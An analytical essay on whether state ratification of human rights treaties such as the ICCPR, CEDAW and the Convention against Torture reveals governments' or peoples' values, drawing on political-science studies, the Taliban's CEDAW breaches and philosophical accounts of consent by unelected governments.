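Recent growth has not come mainly from democracies. The two newest parties to the ICCPR are South Sudan, which joined in 2024, and Oman, which joined in November 2025. V-Dem rates both as closed autocracies. Taiwan, a liberal democracy, is not on the list because the UN rejected its deposit after its elected legislature ratified the treaty in 2009.

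### How much say do voters have in a democracy?

So far we have counted each democracy as though its people had authorised the treaty. This overstates popular consent, because in many countries the constitution traditionally left treaties to the executive, and legislatures gained a role only gradually. Verdier and Versteeg (2018), in *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*, traced the rules in 101 countries from 1815 to 2013 and found a sustained trend towards involving the legislature. Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021), in *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law*, extended the data to 108 countries.

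In the 101-country sample, which included a good number of states that were not fully democratic, the correlation between democracy and legislative involvement in treaty-making was close to zero. Many authoritarian constitutions require a vote by an assembly that the ruling party controls, and several long-standing democracies require no legislative vote.

Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India all joined the ICCPR between 1976 and 1980 by executive decision, without needing a parliamentary vote. In these systems, a treaty has no direct effect in the courts until a statute gives it one, so parliament controls what the treaty does at home but not whether the government ratifies it. Australia's parliament has never made the ICCPR directly enforceable, although some Australian statutes implement parts of it. Australian voters could have punished the government at the next election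 for ratifying in 1980, if they had heard about it and cared about it more than issues such as taxes.

Where parliaments vote on ratification, they vote on many treaties. *International Treaty Ratification Votes Database (ITRVD), version #1.0*, by Ostermann, Böller and colleagues, contains 6,010 ratification votes held between 1990 and 2019 in a group of countries that includes Finland, France, Germany and Turkey, or about 200 votes a year. These votes have some value because they give elected members a chance to object, but few voters can have followed more than a handful of them.

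A legislature shows its control most clearly when it stops a treaty. President Carter signed CEDAW in 1980, but the US Senate has never given the consent required for ratification. Across 220 environmental treaties, requiring a legislative supermajority also made states less likely to join. A count of ratifications includes countries where one ruler's approval was enough, but leaves out a country whose elected senators had the power to refuse.

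A stricter test would count only countries where the legislature can effectively check the executive. V-Dem's liberal democracies are the closest match. They make up 30 of the ICCPR's 163 rated parties (18%) and hold about 9% of the population of party states. The test is crude, since the United States lost that classification in 2025 even though its Senate can still block a treaty. But it gives some idea of how much the numbers shrink when "democracy" requires that representatives have a say in ratification.

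### Being a party does not mean accepting every article

Each of these counts treats ratification as acceptance of the whole treaty. When Pakistan ratified the ICCPR in 2010, its reservations made Article 19, which protects freedom of expression, apply only where it did not conflict with Pakistan's constitution and Sharia law. With those reservations in place, ratification was little evidence of Pakistan's position on whether a government may jail a journalist. Other states objected, and Pakistan withdrew most of its reservations the next year, but a table of parties would have listed Pakistan the same way before and after.

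What counts as a reservation is not always clear. When Algeria ratified, it attached what it called interpretative declarations, including one on equality in marriage. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Portugal objected in 1990 that these were really reservations and were incompatible with the treaty's purpose.

Democracies make reservations too. The CCPR Centre's *List of ICCPR reservations* names seven states with a reservation or declaration on Article 21, which protects peaceful assembly. Five of them are democracies by V-Dem's measure: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Trinidad and Tobago. The others are India and Monaco. A government that expects its courts to apply a treaty has good reason to check the text for provisions that could cause problems, while one that expects to ignore the treaty can accept it without reservations. Subtracting the states with reservations would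 therefore remove some of the more serious ratifications.

States have joined CEDAW both with sweeping reservations and with none. Saudi Arabia joined in 2000 with a reservation that frees it from any term that conflicts with Islamic law. Afghanistan joined in 2003, under an interim government that had not yet faced a national election, and UNHCR's *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women, 1979* lists no reservation or declaration for it. The Taliban, who bar girls from secondary school, now rule a state bound by every article. Britain ratified in 1986 with a list of reservations, so on paper it accepted less of the treaty than Afghanistan did.

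## Why do repressive governments ratify treaties they then break?

The record of the Convention against Torture (CAT) shows that many governments join treaties they do not mean to keep, so ratification alone is not strong evidence of a government's values. Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, looked at the states that had ratified the CAT without reservation between 1987 and 2004. In an average year, 83% of them had at least one reported case of torture by officials. Among ratifying states, 81% broke the treaty in the year they ratified it, so a change in circumstances is an unlikely explanation.

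A large country can fail the one-case test because of a single brutal police station. Powell and Staton also used a higher threshold of at least 50 reported cases. By that measure, 42% of all ratifying states and 30% of ratifying democracies broke the treaty in an average year. Ratification is harder to explain in dictatorships than in democracies, because a dictator has no voters or independent legislature pressing for it. Political scientists have studied this puzzle mostly through the CAT, and their explanations have quite different implications for what a government values.

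### Opposition parties and cheap concessions

Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, compared dictatorships between 1985 and 1996. He called a country a dictatorship if it filled its executive or its legislature without contested elections, which is a narrower category than V-Dem's autocracies. None of the dictatorships without torture ratified the CAT in those years. Those that tortured occasionally ratified at a rate of 3.4% a year, and those that tortured frequently at 5.8%. On a second measure of torture, the rate fell among the worst cases but was still higher than among dictatorships with no allegations against them. Among democracies, those that did not torture ratified fastest.

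Vreeland attributes both the torture and the ratification to legal opposition parties. In a one-party state, few people dare defy the government, so the police torture fewer of them. If the dictator tolerates other parties, people begin to test what they may say. Some go further than the dictator will accept, and the police torture more. The parties also use their little bargaining power to ask for concessions, and joining the CAT is one that demands little of the dictator. In Chile, General Pinochet legalised several parties in 1987, signed the CAT the same year and ratified it in 1988.

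On this account, a ratification is evidence of the opposition's values. The parties that pressed Pinochet wanted the torture to stop, so the ratification is weak evidence that an organised part of Chilean society cared about the norm, but no evidence that Pinochet did.

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, raised two objections. The first is that the parties gain nothing by asking for the treaty unless it restrains a dictator, and Vreeland has not explained how it would. This seems answerable, since a party might want a promise to quote back at the government even if no court will enforce it. The second objection, which is statistical, is more serious. Vreeland's theory requires that torture stop predicting ratification once he controls for opposition parties, and in his regressions it does. But Hollyer and Rosendorff found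 that this happens only if the regression also includes many other variables. When it includes only torture and parties, both predict joining. The two occur together so often that their effects are hard to separate in the data.

### Signing as a threat

Hollyer and Rosendorff argue that some dictators sign treaties to show their opponents that they do not intend to comply.

The argument depends on the CAT's requirement that each party prosecute or extradite a suspected torturer found on its territory. A ruler who signs, tortures and then loses power therefore risks a trial abroad. A ruler determined to stay in office can accept that risk, while one who might someday step down would rather avoid it. The opposition cannot directly observe how determined a ruler is, so it judges by whether the ruler signs. It expects a ruler who signs to fight to the end and resists less, whereas a ruler who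 doesn't sign looks weaker and faces more resistance.

Hollyer and Rosendorff tested this on 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, 74 of which never signed. The rulers who later signed scored about a third of a standard deviation worse on torture than those who never did. They also stayed in office longer than similar rulers who had not signed. Torture and opposition activity both seemed to fall after a regime signed, though Hollyer and Rosendorff call the evidence on opposition activity only suggestive.

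If Hollyer and Rosendorff are right, ratification by a dictator is evidence that he rejects the norm. But their theory requires opposition leaders to notice a signature at the UN and draw a rather subtle conclusion from it, which is a lot to expect. The finding that rulers who sign stay in power longer also has a simpler explanation, which Hollyer and Rosendorff include among their own. Determined rulers may both sign more often and last longer, even if nobody pays attention to the signature.

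Pinochet's case supports only half of the theory. He ratified the CAT in 1988 and lost a plebiscite on his rule the same year, so joining did not keep him in office. But it did put him at legal risk. British police arrested him in London in 1998 at Spain's request, and the House of Lords held that he had no immunity for torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the treaty.

It is also unclear how far the pattern extends beyond torture treaties. *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2012) ran similar tests on four agreements, using one index of torture and one of general political repression. Future ratifiers had a clearly worse record on both indexes only for the Genocide Convention. For the CAT, the difference was clear only on the torture index. For the ICCPR, it was borderline on the torture index and indistinguishable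 from zero on the other, and for the ICCPR's complaints protocol there was no clear difference on either. These results support saying that a bad record did not keep dictators out of the ICCPR, which contains Article 19, but not that the worst governments were especially drawn to it.

### Rewards from abroad

In *Rewards for Ratification*, Nielsen and Simmons (2014) tested the more familiar suspicion that poor countries ratify to please donors, and found little sign that ratifying brought rewards. They followed 120 developing countries from 1986 to 2010 and examined four commitments: the ICCPR, its complaints protocol, the CAT, and the CAT's optional article on individual complaints. Countries that ratified did not go on to receive more aid, trade agreements or investment agreements. Press releases from the US State Department and the European Union almost never praised governments that had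 ratified.

Their result counts against bribery as a general explanation, although a government might still ratify in the hope of a reward that never comes. One exception is an EU scheme that offers tariff cuts to poorer countries that ratify a list of treaties, including the ICCPR, CEDAW and the CAT. Pakistan ratified the ICCPR and the CAT in 2010 and entered that scheme in 2014. A test like Nielsen and Simmons's may miss this kind of reward, because a tariff cut that the EU grants on its own is neither aid nor a trade agreement.

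The complaints procedures are harder to explain, because a government that accepts one lets its own victims bring complaints against it to a committee of experts. *Empowering your victims*, an article in The Review of International Organizations, argues that repressive governments accept these procedures to send a signal of commitment to the EU, which has a lasting interest in human rights. This is in some tension with Nielsen and Simmons, who included two such procedures in their study and found no reward for accepting them. Perhaps governments send the signal but the EU seldom responds to it.

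Nielsen thinks domestic politics is more likely to explain ratification. Some new democratic leaders ratify to make a return to dictatorship harder, and some semi-autocratic leaders ratify to appease an opposition without giving up power. He adds that treaties may bind autocrats more than they expect.

### Weak courts and bad forecasts

Powell and Staton explain the breaches through the courts at home. In their model, a government that stays outside a treaty pays a price in reputation. If it joins and then represses somebody, the victim can sue. An effective court would punish the government heavily, and an ineffective one would do nothing. The victim has to decide whether suing is worth the trouble, so she sues only if

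*chance that the court is effective × what she would recover > cost of suing.*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a torture victim could recover $4,000 and that suing would cost her $500. She sues only if she thinks the court has more than a one-in-eight chance of ruling against the government. In a country where everyone knows the judges obey the president, she doesn't sue. The government can then join the treaty, keep its reputation and go on torturing without facing lawsuits. A government with strong courts would face them, so it will tend either to stay out of the treaty or to join and comply.

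Other theories do not easily account for the data that this one was built to explain. If a government ratified to constrain itself or to make a credible promise, it should comply for at least the first year. If ratification had no consequences, every state would ratify every treaty without reservations. Powell and Staton also measured judicial effectiveness directly instead of using democracy as a proxy, because some elected governments have weak courts. They report that judicial effectiveness affects what states do, and they take this as a sign that the treaty is not irrelevant.

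On this explanation, ratification is almost no evidence of whether a government shares a treaty's values. The government in the model neither likes nor dislikes the norm. It ratifies to avoid looking like an outcast, and its ratification shows that it isn't afraid of its judges.

Beth Simmons, Nielsen's co-author, took a more hopeful view in her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. As Hollyer and Rosendorff describe it, she holds that most governments ratify because they intend to comply. She calls those that ratify and carry on as before "false positives", and observes that they tend to be authoritarian. She thinks they are short-sighted or misjudge the future, for instance by expecting that nobody will ever hold them to the treaty.

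Simmons's term "false positives" is useful even to someone who doubts her explanation, because it lets us treat the problem as one of error rates. Ratification can still be informative if false positives are rare, and Simmons may be right that most ratifiers are sincere. But half of the parties to the main treaties are non-democratic, and she finds most of the false positives among them.

### Do the treaties change anything?

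A repressive government's ratification would look less hollow if its behaviour improved afterwards, but researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether such governments do improve.

Hathaway (2002) compared countries that had joined the Convention against Torture with countries that had not, and found more torture among those that had joined. She warned that her analysis could not show whether the treaty caused the difference or whether some other factor explained both joining and torture. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) described a widening gap between promises and practice. According to their figures, as reported by Hollyer and Rosendorff, the average state had ratified 80% of the available human rights treaties by 2000, while 35% of states had reportedly violated them. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that the treaties had little or no effect on the worst repressors.

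Other researchers found that the effect of ratification depends on the country. *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights?* (Neumayer, 2005) found that ratification tends to go with improvement in more democratic countries and in those whose citizens take part in more international non-governmental organisations. In very autocratic countries with weak civil society, it was associated with no change or more violations. Simmons found small but statistically significant improvements after some treaties, mainly in countries moving towards democracy, where people can organise around the treaty and still have unmet rights to demand.

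Women's rights may follow a different pattern. Hill's *Democracy and compliance with human rights treaties* tested whether CEDAW works best in full democracies or in partial ones and found support for neither idea, and the treaty's effectiveness did not seem to depend on democracy. A dictator gives up less power by letting women open bank accounts than by letting newspapers criticise him, so some autocrats may well keep more of their promises under CEDAW than under the ICCPR.

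All these results depend on how researchers measure abuse, and the political scientist Christopher Fariss has argued that the usual measures mislead. Researchers code them from annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Over the decades, those monitors gained better sources, looked into more kinds of abuse and applied stricter standards. In a hypothetical country, police tortured 100 people in 1985, of whom monitors heard about 20, and 60 people in 2005, of whom monitors heard about 50. Torture fell by 40%, but reported cases more than doubled. More states had also ratified by 2005, so a simple comparison would link ratification with worse behaviour. Fariss built a statistical model that allows for the changing standard. PoliSciData's *Treaty Ratification Boosts Human Rights* summarises his article as finding that the apparent link between ratification and repression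 comes from the changing standard of accountability, and that ratifying countries in fact show more respect for rights.

In *Treaties and Human Rights*, Chilton and Posner (2018) doubt the new positive findings because both ratifications and corrected human rights scores have risen over several decades. Two things that rise steadily will appear related even if neither affects the other. Each year's value also depends heavily on the year before, which makes chance patterns look more certain than they are. Fariss's correction is a good reason to distrust the old finding that treaties are associated with more torture, but it does not establish that treaties reduce torture.

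The whole dispute stems from a selection problem. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* notes that nobody assigns treaties to states at random. A government may ratify because it is already about to reform, which makes the treaty look effective. The rulers Hollyer and Rosendorff describe sign because they expect a fight, which makes the treaty look harmful. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing countries of similar wealth and politics, or by following each country before and after it joins. Powell and Staton estimated the decisions to ratify and to violate together, since a government probably thinks about both at once. None of these methods can fully account for a government's private intentions, which anyone who treats ratification as evidence of values wants to know.

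A lottery made it possible to test a narrower question, which is how international review affects what governments do. In the Universal Periodic Review, diplomats from other states examine each UN member's human rights record, and the UN drew lots to decide when each country would be reviewed. Schmidt (2025) used that draw as a natural experiment in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*. When a country came under review, its government became more likely to release political prisoners and to put officials on trial for past abuses. It also became less likely to set up a truth commission, which might have uncovered more abuses. Schmidt found no change in how far governments respected human rights. The reforms were most likely where courts put the fewest limits on the executive, because such a government can act quickly when it wants to look good.

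Every UN member goes through the review regardless of which treaties it has ratified, so Schmidt's study is about the effects of being watched and cannot settle whether ratification works. It is still the cleanest evidence of the last few years, and it describes governments that act to appear compliant and hide what would embarrass them. A broader review of treaty research, summarised by Steven Hoffman for Democracy Without Borders, points a similar way. It found that treaties that had an impact worked through social pressure and norms, while studies of the longer-term legal effects of ratification found much smaller effects.

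At most, we can safely conclude that ratification sometimes improves a government's behaviour a little, mostly where people have some freedom to organise. There is no reliable evidence that the harshest dictatorships behave better after ratifying.

### How much one ratification reveals

An invented example shows what this means for ratification as evidence. Of 200 governments, 100 endorse a norm and 100 do not. Of those that endorse it, 95% ratify the treaty, and slow legislatures hold up the rest. Of those that do not, 85% ratify anyway, because joining requires little of them and staying out looks bad.

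Then 95 endorsing governments and 85 others ratify, 180 in all. Of these, 95 endorse the norm, or about 53%. Before hearing about the ratification, an observer would have put the odds at even. Learning of it moves her estimate by three percentage points. In general,

*odds after ratification = odds before × (rate among endorsers ÷ rate among others),*

and here the last term is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. An act that nearly everyone performs for one reason or another says little about anyone's reason.

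In this example, an observer would learn more about a government's views if it did not ratify. Of the 20 governments that fail to ratify, only 5 endorse the norm, so the observer should put the chance that a non-ratifier endorses it at 25%. Real cases are harder to interpret because a legislature may keep a state out, as with the United States and CEDAW.

The total number of ratifications is also weak evidence of how many governments endorse the norm. At these rates, 87% of governments would ratify if only 20% endorsed the norm, and 93% would if 80% endorsed it. A researcher who sees a long list of parties therefore cannot tell whether most governments accept the norm.

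The 85% figure is invented but plausible. Only six of the 193 UN members have not joined CEDAW. Suppose a fifth of the members, 39 governments, reject its norm of equality between women and men. Even if that group includes all six that have not joined, the other 33 have, which is 85% of the group. Anyone who thinks that governments which reject women's equality rarely ratify must therefore already believe that almost every government accepts it.

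When a dictatorship ratifies the Convention against Torture (CAT), that may even be evidence that it tortures more. In Vreeland's data, the annual ratification rate is 5.8% for dictatorships that torture frequently and 3.4% for those that torture occasionally. If a dictatorship is equally likely to be either kind, learning that it ratified this year raises the probability that it tortures frequently from 50% to 63% (5.8 / (5.8 + 3.4)).

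Hollyer and Rosendorff's theory suggests that a government may accept a burdensome commitment to frighten its opponents. So although a more burdensome commitment should in principle be better evidence of sincerity, because fewer insincere governments would make it, accepting one shows only that a government wanted something enough to bear the burden.

These figures also concern only what governments endorse, and their people may think differently.

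### What a breach reveals

A breach sometimes shows that the government never meant its promise, but not always. If a government's leaders order torture in the same month that its foreign ministry sends off the ratification, the consent was insincere and should not count as evidence of the government's values.

But many breaches are the acts of individual officials and are only weak evidence that their government rejects the norm. Torture often happens in police cells far from the capital, and a ministry that wants to stop it may lack the money or control to do so. Powell and Staton's figure of 83% includes any state with a single reported case. Few people would conclude from one beating in a Belgian police station that Belgium rejects the ban on torture.

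In other cases the government breaks the norm deliberately but thinks rejecting it in public would be too damaging. The governments Schmidt describes, which released some prisoners and avoided truth commissions, seem to have done this. A government hides only what it expects somebody to mind, so concealment is a clue to whose disapproval it fears. A government that hides torture from foreign diplomats is worried about its standing abroad, and one that also hides it from its own newspapers probably thinks its people would object. Hiding it from the newspapers is therefore indirect evidence of what the population values, and may be better evidence than the ratification was.

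The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, made a similar point in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Nicaragua had sued over the mining of its harbours and American support for armed rebels. The court had to decide whether customary law banned such acts, even though states had often used force against one another. It reasoned that a rule can be customary law even if states don't follow it perfectly. If a state acts against a recognised rule but defends itself by citing an exception within that rule, the court said, its defence confirms the rule, whether or not the exception covers what it did.

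The remark distinguishes between two governments that act identically in jailing the journalist. One says that the journalist's article endangered national security, a purpose for which Article 19 of the ICCPR allows restrictions on expression. That government has accepted that it needs a reason of that kind. The other says that nobody has a right to criticise the president. It rejects the rule, and its conduct is evidence against the claim that all states accept free expression.

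The court, however, was asking whether a rule exists in law, and what governments feel obliged to say in public is evidence of that even when their excuses are false. The same excuses are much weaker evidence of what governments value, and weaker still of what their people value, since they may show only that a government has competent lawyers.

Who is listening may also affect what governments feel obliged to say. *The End of Autocratic Norm Adaptation* (Donno et al., 2025) argues that many authoritarian governments carried out liberal reforms after the Cold War as a strategic response to norms that Western powers promoted. The United States is now withdrawing its support for democracy and human rights. If those governments reformed only to please Washington, more of them should soon start rejecting the norms openly. Donno and colleagues expect the reforms to be more durable than that would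 suggest.

### Afghanistan under the Taliban

Afghanistan remains a party to CEDAW, but breaching it is official policy under the Taliban, who have governed the country since August 2021. *Two years ago, Canada and its allies moved to bring Afghanistan to the ICJ* (Ahmadi and Kersten, 2026) refers to more than 100 edicts and decrees that control women's lives. The Taliban have shut women out of jobs, public spaces and schooling beyond the sixth grade, according to Arab News' *ICC will unseal arrest warrants for 4 Taliban leaders* (2026). CEDAW guarantees women equality in both work and education. Remote police stations or a lack of money cannot explain this breach, because the government itself issues and publishes the orders.

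In September 2024, Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, supported by 22 other states, invoked CEDAW's disputes clause and formally called on Afghanistan to stop violating the treaty. The clause requires negotiation first. If that fails, either side may request arbitration, and if they cannot agree within six months on how to organise it, either may take the case to the ICJ.

Two years later the case had not got past the first step. Garg (2026), in *Recognition Without Release*, reports that the Dutch government told its parliament in December 2025 that the four states had invited Afghanistan to negotiate and were organising the talks, but would not say more. By late October 2026, no one had publicly reported a meeting with the Taliban for these talks or a request for arbitration. Arnpriester (2026), in *For Women and Girls in Afghanistan, Now Is the Moment*, argued that the four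 states owed the public an answer on whether negotiation had failed. Garg suggests that the states may fear appearing to recognise the Taliban, or giving them an opening to take Afghanistan out of the treaty. Ahmadi and Kersten also mention the possibility that Germany prefers to work with the Taliban on returning migrants.

Criminal proceedings at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals under a different treaty, have moved further. On 5 October 2026 the ICC (2026) unsealed arrest warrants against four senior Taliban figures, including their supreme leader, Haibatullah Akhundzada. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the four are responsible for the crime against humanity of persecuting women and girls. The warrants may eventually lead to trials, but they will not produce a ruling on whether Afghanistan has broken CEDAW.

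The Taliban have replied in two ways, and the remark in the Nicaragua case applies differently to each. ABC News' *Taliban say it's absurd to accuse them of gender discrimination* reports that, after the four states' announcement, a deputy spokesman called the accusation absurd and said that human rights were protected in Afghanistan and nobody faced discrimination. This denies well-documented facts, but it assumes that discrimination would be something to answer for. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Taliban Say It's Absurd to Accuse Them of Gender Discrimination*, the Taliban also maintain that their policies follow their own interpretation of Islamic law and that foreign criticism is interference. CEDAW contains no exception for religious law, and Afghanistan did not reserve one when it joined. This second defence relies on grounds outside the rule, so it does not confirm the rule and probably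 amounts to rejecting it.

The first reply was aimed at foreign critics, while the edicts are addressed to Afghans, so the edicts are the better guide to what the Taliban believe. A table of ratifications still lists Afghanistan as a full party. Whether a treaty should outlast such a change of government is a separate question, but the entry is not evidence of the present rulers' values.

Afghanistan's ratification of CEDAW is no better as evidence of what Afghans value, since neither the interim government that joined the treaty nor the Taliban came to power through a national election. The four states distinguish legal duty from representation. They do not recognise the Taliban as the legitimate leaders of the Afghan population, but they insist that the Taliban "remain responsible" for Afghanistan's obligations under CEDAW (quoted in Pajhwok, *IEA asked to cease violations of women, girls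 rights*, 2024).

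## Can an unelected government consent on behalf of its people?

Under international law, an unelected government can bind its state to a treaty, and courts take little interest in how it came to power. Whether it can also agree to one on its people's behalf is a moral question, and most philosophers who have written about it think it usually cannot.

### Who can bind a state

The classic case began in January 1917, when Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's minister of war, overthrew the president. He introduced a new constitution and ruled until he left the country in August 1919. In 1922 a later government passed a law cancelling his contracts, including a debt to the Royal Bank of Canada and a British-owned company's oil concession. Britain complained on behalf of both companies, and the two countries asked William Howard Taft, Chief Justice of the United States, to arbitrate.

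Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had seized power unconstitutionally and that Britain itself had never recognised his government. Taft rejected both arguments in 1923. Tinoco had run the whole country for more than two years, so he could bind it however he had come to power. Taft gave less weight to other governments' refusal to recognise him because some had refused out of disapproval of the coup, not doubt about his control. Even so, neither company got what it wanted, because the bank had paid out money that it should have known Tinoco and his brother would take abroad for themselves, and the oil concession broke Tinoco's own constitution.

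Lawyers call this test effective control, and later practice has mostly followed it. The exceptions have not reliably favoured elected governments. After Haiti's army overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991, the UN went on dealing with his representatives. But the Khmer Rouge also kept Cambodia's UN seat after losing the capital, which allowed it to sign the ICCPR.

Article 46 of the Vienna Convention contains the narrow exception for a state whose representative obviously broke a fundamental rule of its own law. In 2002 the ICJ considered a border agreement that General Gowon, Nigeria's military ruler, had signed with Cameroon's president in 1975. Nigeria argued that its Supreme Military Council had also needed to approve the agreement. The court replied that Cameroon had no duty to keep up with Nigeria's constitutional rules, and that limits on a head of state's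 powers are not obvious to outsiders unless the state has properly publicised them. Nigeria's argument was about which military officers had to approve the agreement, and whether Nigerians had elected any of them was legally irrelevant.

Only a state can invoke Article 46, so it doesn't help citizens who think their ruler had no right to sign. The Vienna Convention's rules on coercion also protect governments rather than populations. A treaty is void if another state obtained it by unlawful force or by threatening the official who signed it. Neither rule covers force that a ruler uses against his own people. No general rule reserves treaty-making for democracies, although some bodies, such as the European Union, admit only democratic members (van Rooyen, 2019, *The Legitimacy of International Law*).

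These rules were designed, sensibly, to protect the other party to an agreement. A country that settles a border with a neighbouring general needs to know that the border will still be there when the general has gone. But the rules would work equally well if everybody in the general's country had opposed the deal.

### Rights that outlast the government

Human rights treaties also have a rule that directly concerns the population. In October 1997, two months after North Korea announced that it was leaving the ICCPR, the Human Rights Committee adopted General Comment 26, which explains why no state can leave the covenant.

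The committee reasoned partly from the ICCPR's complaints protocol, which was adopted the same day and allows states to withdraw. It inferred that the drafters had left a withdrawal clause out of the ICCPR on purpose.

The committee also said that the treaty's rights "belong to the people living in the territory". Once people have the treaty's protection, they keep it even if the government changes, the state breaks up, or the state tries to take it away. The committee had already acted on this view in 1992, during the break-up of Yugoslavia, when it asked Bosnia, Croatia and what remained of Yugoslavia to report on how they were respecting the ICCPR. North Korea submitted its next report in 2000, and the committee examined it the following year.

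Under General Comment 26, therefore, the treaty rights belong to North Koreans, even though their government joined the treaty in 1981 and tried to leave it in 1997 without asking them either time. People can own something they never chose, as a child can own an inheritance, so the committee did not need to claim that North Koreans had agreed to anything. Anyone who claims that they did agree, through their government, needs an argument that is not found in the law.

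### No legitimacy to pass on

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that the legal consent of states is not enough to make an institution legitimate. They are writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), but their argument applies to any institution or treaty whose claim to legitimacy rests on state consent. They reject what they call the Pedigree View, which is that an institution is legitimate if, and only if, states created it through the proper legal procedure.

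Buchanan and Keohane object that a state cannot give legitimacy it does not have, even if it completes the paperwork correctly. Many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights. When such states consent to an institution, "there is no legitimacy to transfer".

A defender of the Pedigree View could reply that requiring every state's consent at least stops strong states from exploiting weak ones. Buchanan and Keohane think the requirement would do more harm than good, because any tyranny could then deny legitimacy to a valuable institution by refusing to join it. They add that weak states are usually in the majority in international bodies, and have more to fear from powerful states acting outside the rules.

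Buchanan and Keohane do not think that democratic consent is sufficient either. A poor democracy can hardly refuse to join the WTO, since staying out would do it serious harm. Voters' influence may be merely nominal by the time a decision has passed from them to ministers to international officials. Democracies also tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane conclude that an institution is presumably illegitimate without the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, and that it also needs other qualities to be legitimate. They suggest that states could confirm their continuing consent by periodically reaffirming the treaty that set up the institution, which the ICCPR does not require its parties to do.

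This argument defeats the simple claim that ratification makes a norm legitimate. But it relies on an all-or-nothing view of a government's authority, which seems too crude. A dictatorship that joins an international vaccination programme has probably done what its people would want, and it would be strange to say its agreement has no value to them. To judge such cases, we need to know what entitles anyone to agree to something for somebody else.

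### What it takes to agree for somebody else

Van Rooyen starts from the idea that requiring a person's consent before imposing an obligation on her protects her control over her own life and her standing as an equal. A state has no life of its own to control. Its independence matters because people govern themselves through it, so its consent matters morally only as a substitute for theirs. A government that consents for its people is like someone who signs for another person under a power of attorney, which that person must have granted.

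As van Rooyen notes, David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that people are almost never asked whether they agree to their government. If legitimacy required each person's consent, almost no treaty would be legitimate, and Norway's ratifications would be no better than North Korea's. Van Rooyen avoids this conclusion by asking what consent protects. A democratic election protects the same things, though less completely, because it gives each person an equal say in choosing who decides. It can therefore authorise a government to join treaties even though voters have not agreed to each one.

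He adds that voters authorise an elected government, as their representative, to use its own judgement, so it may do things they would not have done themselves. This limits what even the best ratification can show about values. Norway's government has the standing to commit Norwegians to Article 19 of the ICCPR, but the commitment does not show how many Norwegians agree with the article.

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, has done much of the work on how democratic a state must be. Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, argues that state consent matters because states are still the main way for ordinary people to hold power to account. It follows that a state's consent has this value only if the state is highly representative of its people. Van Rooyen lists the three conditions that Christiano proposed in an earlier essay:

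- The state makes decisions by majority rule, through liberal democratic institutions.
- It represents minorities adequately, including indigenous peoples.
- Its foreign policy is under some form of democratic control.

The condition about minorities is needed because a majority can outvote the same people every time. In *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, Álvarez (2016) explains that for Christiano, democracy has authority because it publicly treats people's interests as equal. A group that always loses has little reason to see the process that way. When a state with such a group ratifies a treaty, it may speak for most of its people but have a much weaker claim to speak for that group.

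The condition about foreign policy is hard to meet even for established democracies, since ministers and diplomats have traditionally handled treaties, often in secret. Van Rooyen finds it unclear whether Christiano wants legislatures to make these decisions or wants the executive to become more accountable. Australia, for example, joined the ICCPR in 1980 without needing a vote in parliament. Its consent fails the test if legislatures must decide, but may pass if it is enough that voters can remove the ministers responsible.

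Van Rooyen thinks these conditions do not go far enough, because a system that merely adds up people's existing preferences could meet them. He wants citizens to be able to hear one another's arguments and change one another's minds. That requires looser restrictions on speech, an independent press, open government and public institutions that do not favour one party. He concludes that very few states meet this standard, and that the consent of the others does not make most international law legitimate for the people who live in them. Even requiring only that a state be a democracy would exclude about half of the ICCPR's parties.

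Under van Rooyen's conditions, a state's consent to Article 19 would count only if it already left its press free, and its consent to the articles protecting minorities would count only if it already treated them fairly. Consent to human rights treaties would then carry weight only when it came from the countries that least needed to give it. Van Rooyen recognizes this problem and thinks it would be odd to refuse a government's promise to respect rights because it has violated them, since the violations are all the more reason to want the promise.

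In his view, other states may have good reasons to treat an undemocratic government's consent as valid, perhaps because the treaty will restrain the government or improve its people's lives. But that consent alone gives the people no duty to obey the treaty. He would decide case by case whether to accept such consent, because treating a brutal government as a normal partner may strengthen its hold on power.

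### Can a government speak for people who did not elect it?

Christiano and van Rooyen both make democracy the test. John Rawls, whose idea of an overlapping consensus influenced some early work on AI and human rights, thought that some undemocratic governments could also speak for their people. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he described an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan, whose citizens do not choose their rulers in free elections. He called such a country "decent" if it has no aggressive aims, secures basic human rights, and has a legal system whose officials sincerely believe that it serves the common good. Everyone must also belong to a group, and the government must consult bodies that represent each group before it makes important decisions. People may object, and officials must take their objections seriously and give reasons for their answers.

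A government like this has a claim to speak for its people because it has to listen to every part of society and explain its decisions, which some elected governments do badly. If its members regard the consultation as their own way of making decisions, foreigners who refuse to accept the result are imposing their own idea of politics. Rawls therefore thought that liberal countries should treat decent peoples as equals, rather than merely tolerate them for the sake of peace.

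But a real government that fits the description is hard to find. Oman, the newest party to the ICCPR, has some of the features. Its citizens elect a consultative assembly, although political parties are illegal and the sultan holds most of the power. Oman also imprisons people for insulting the sultan, which is difficult to reconcile with a right to object.

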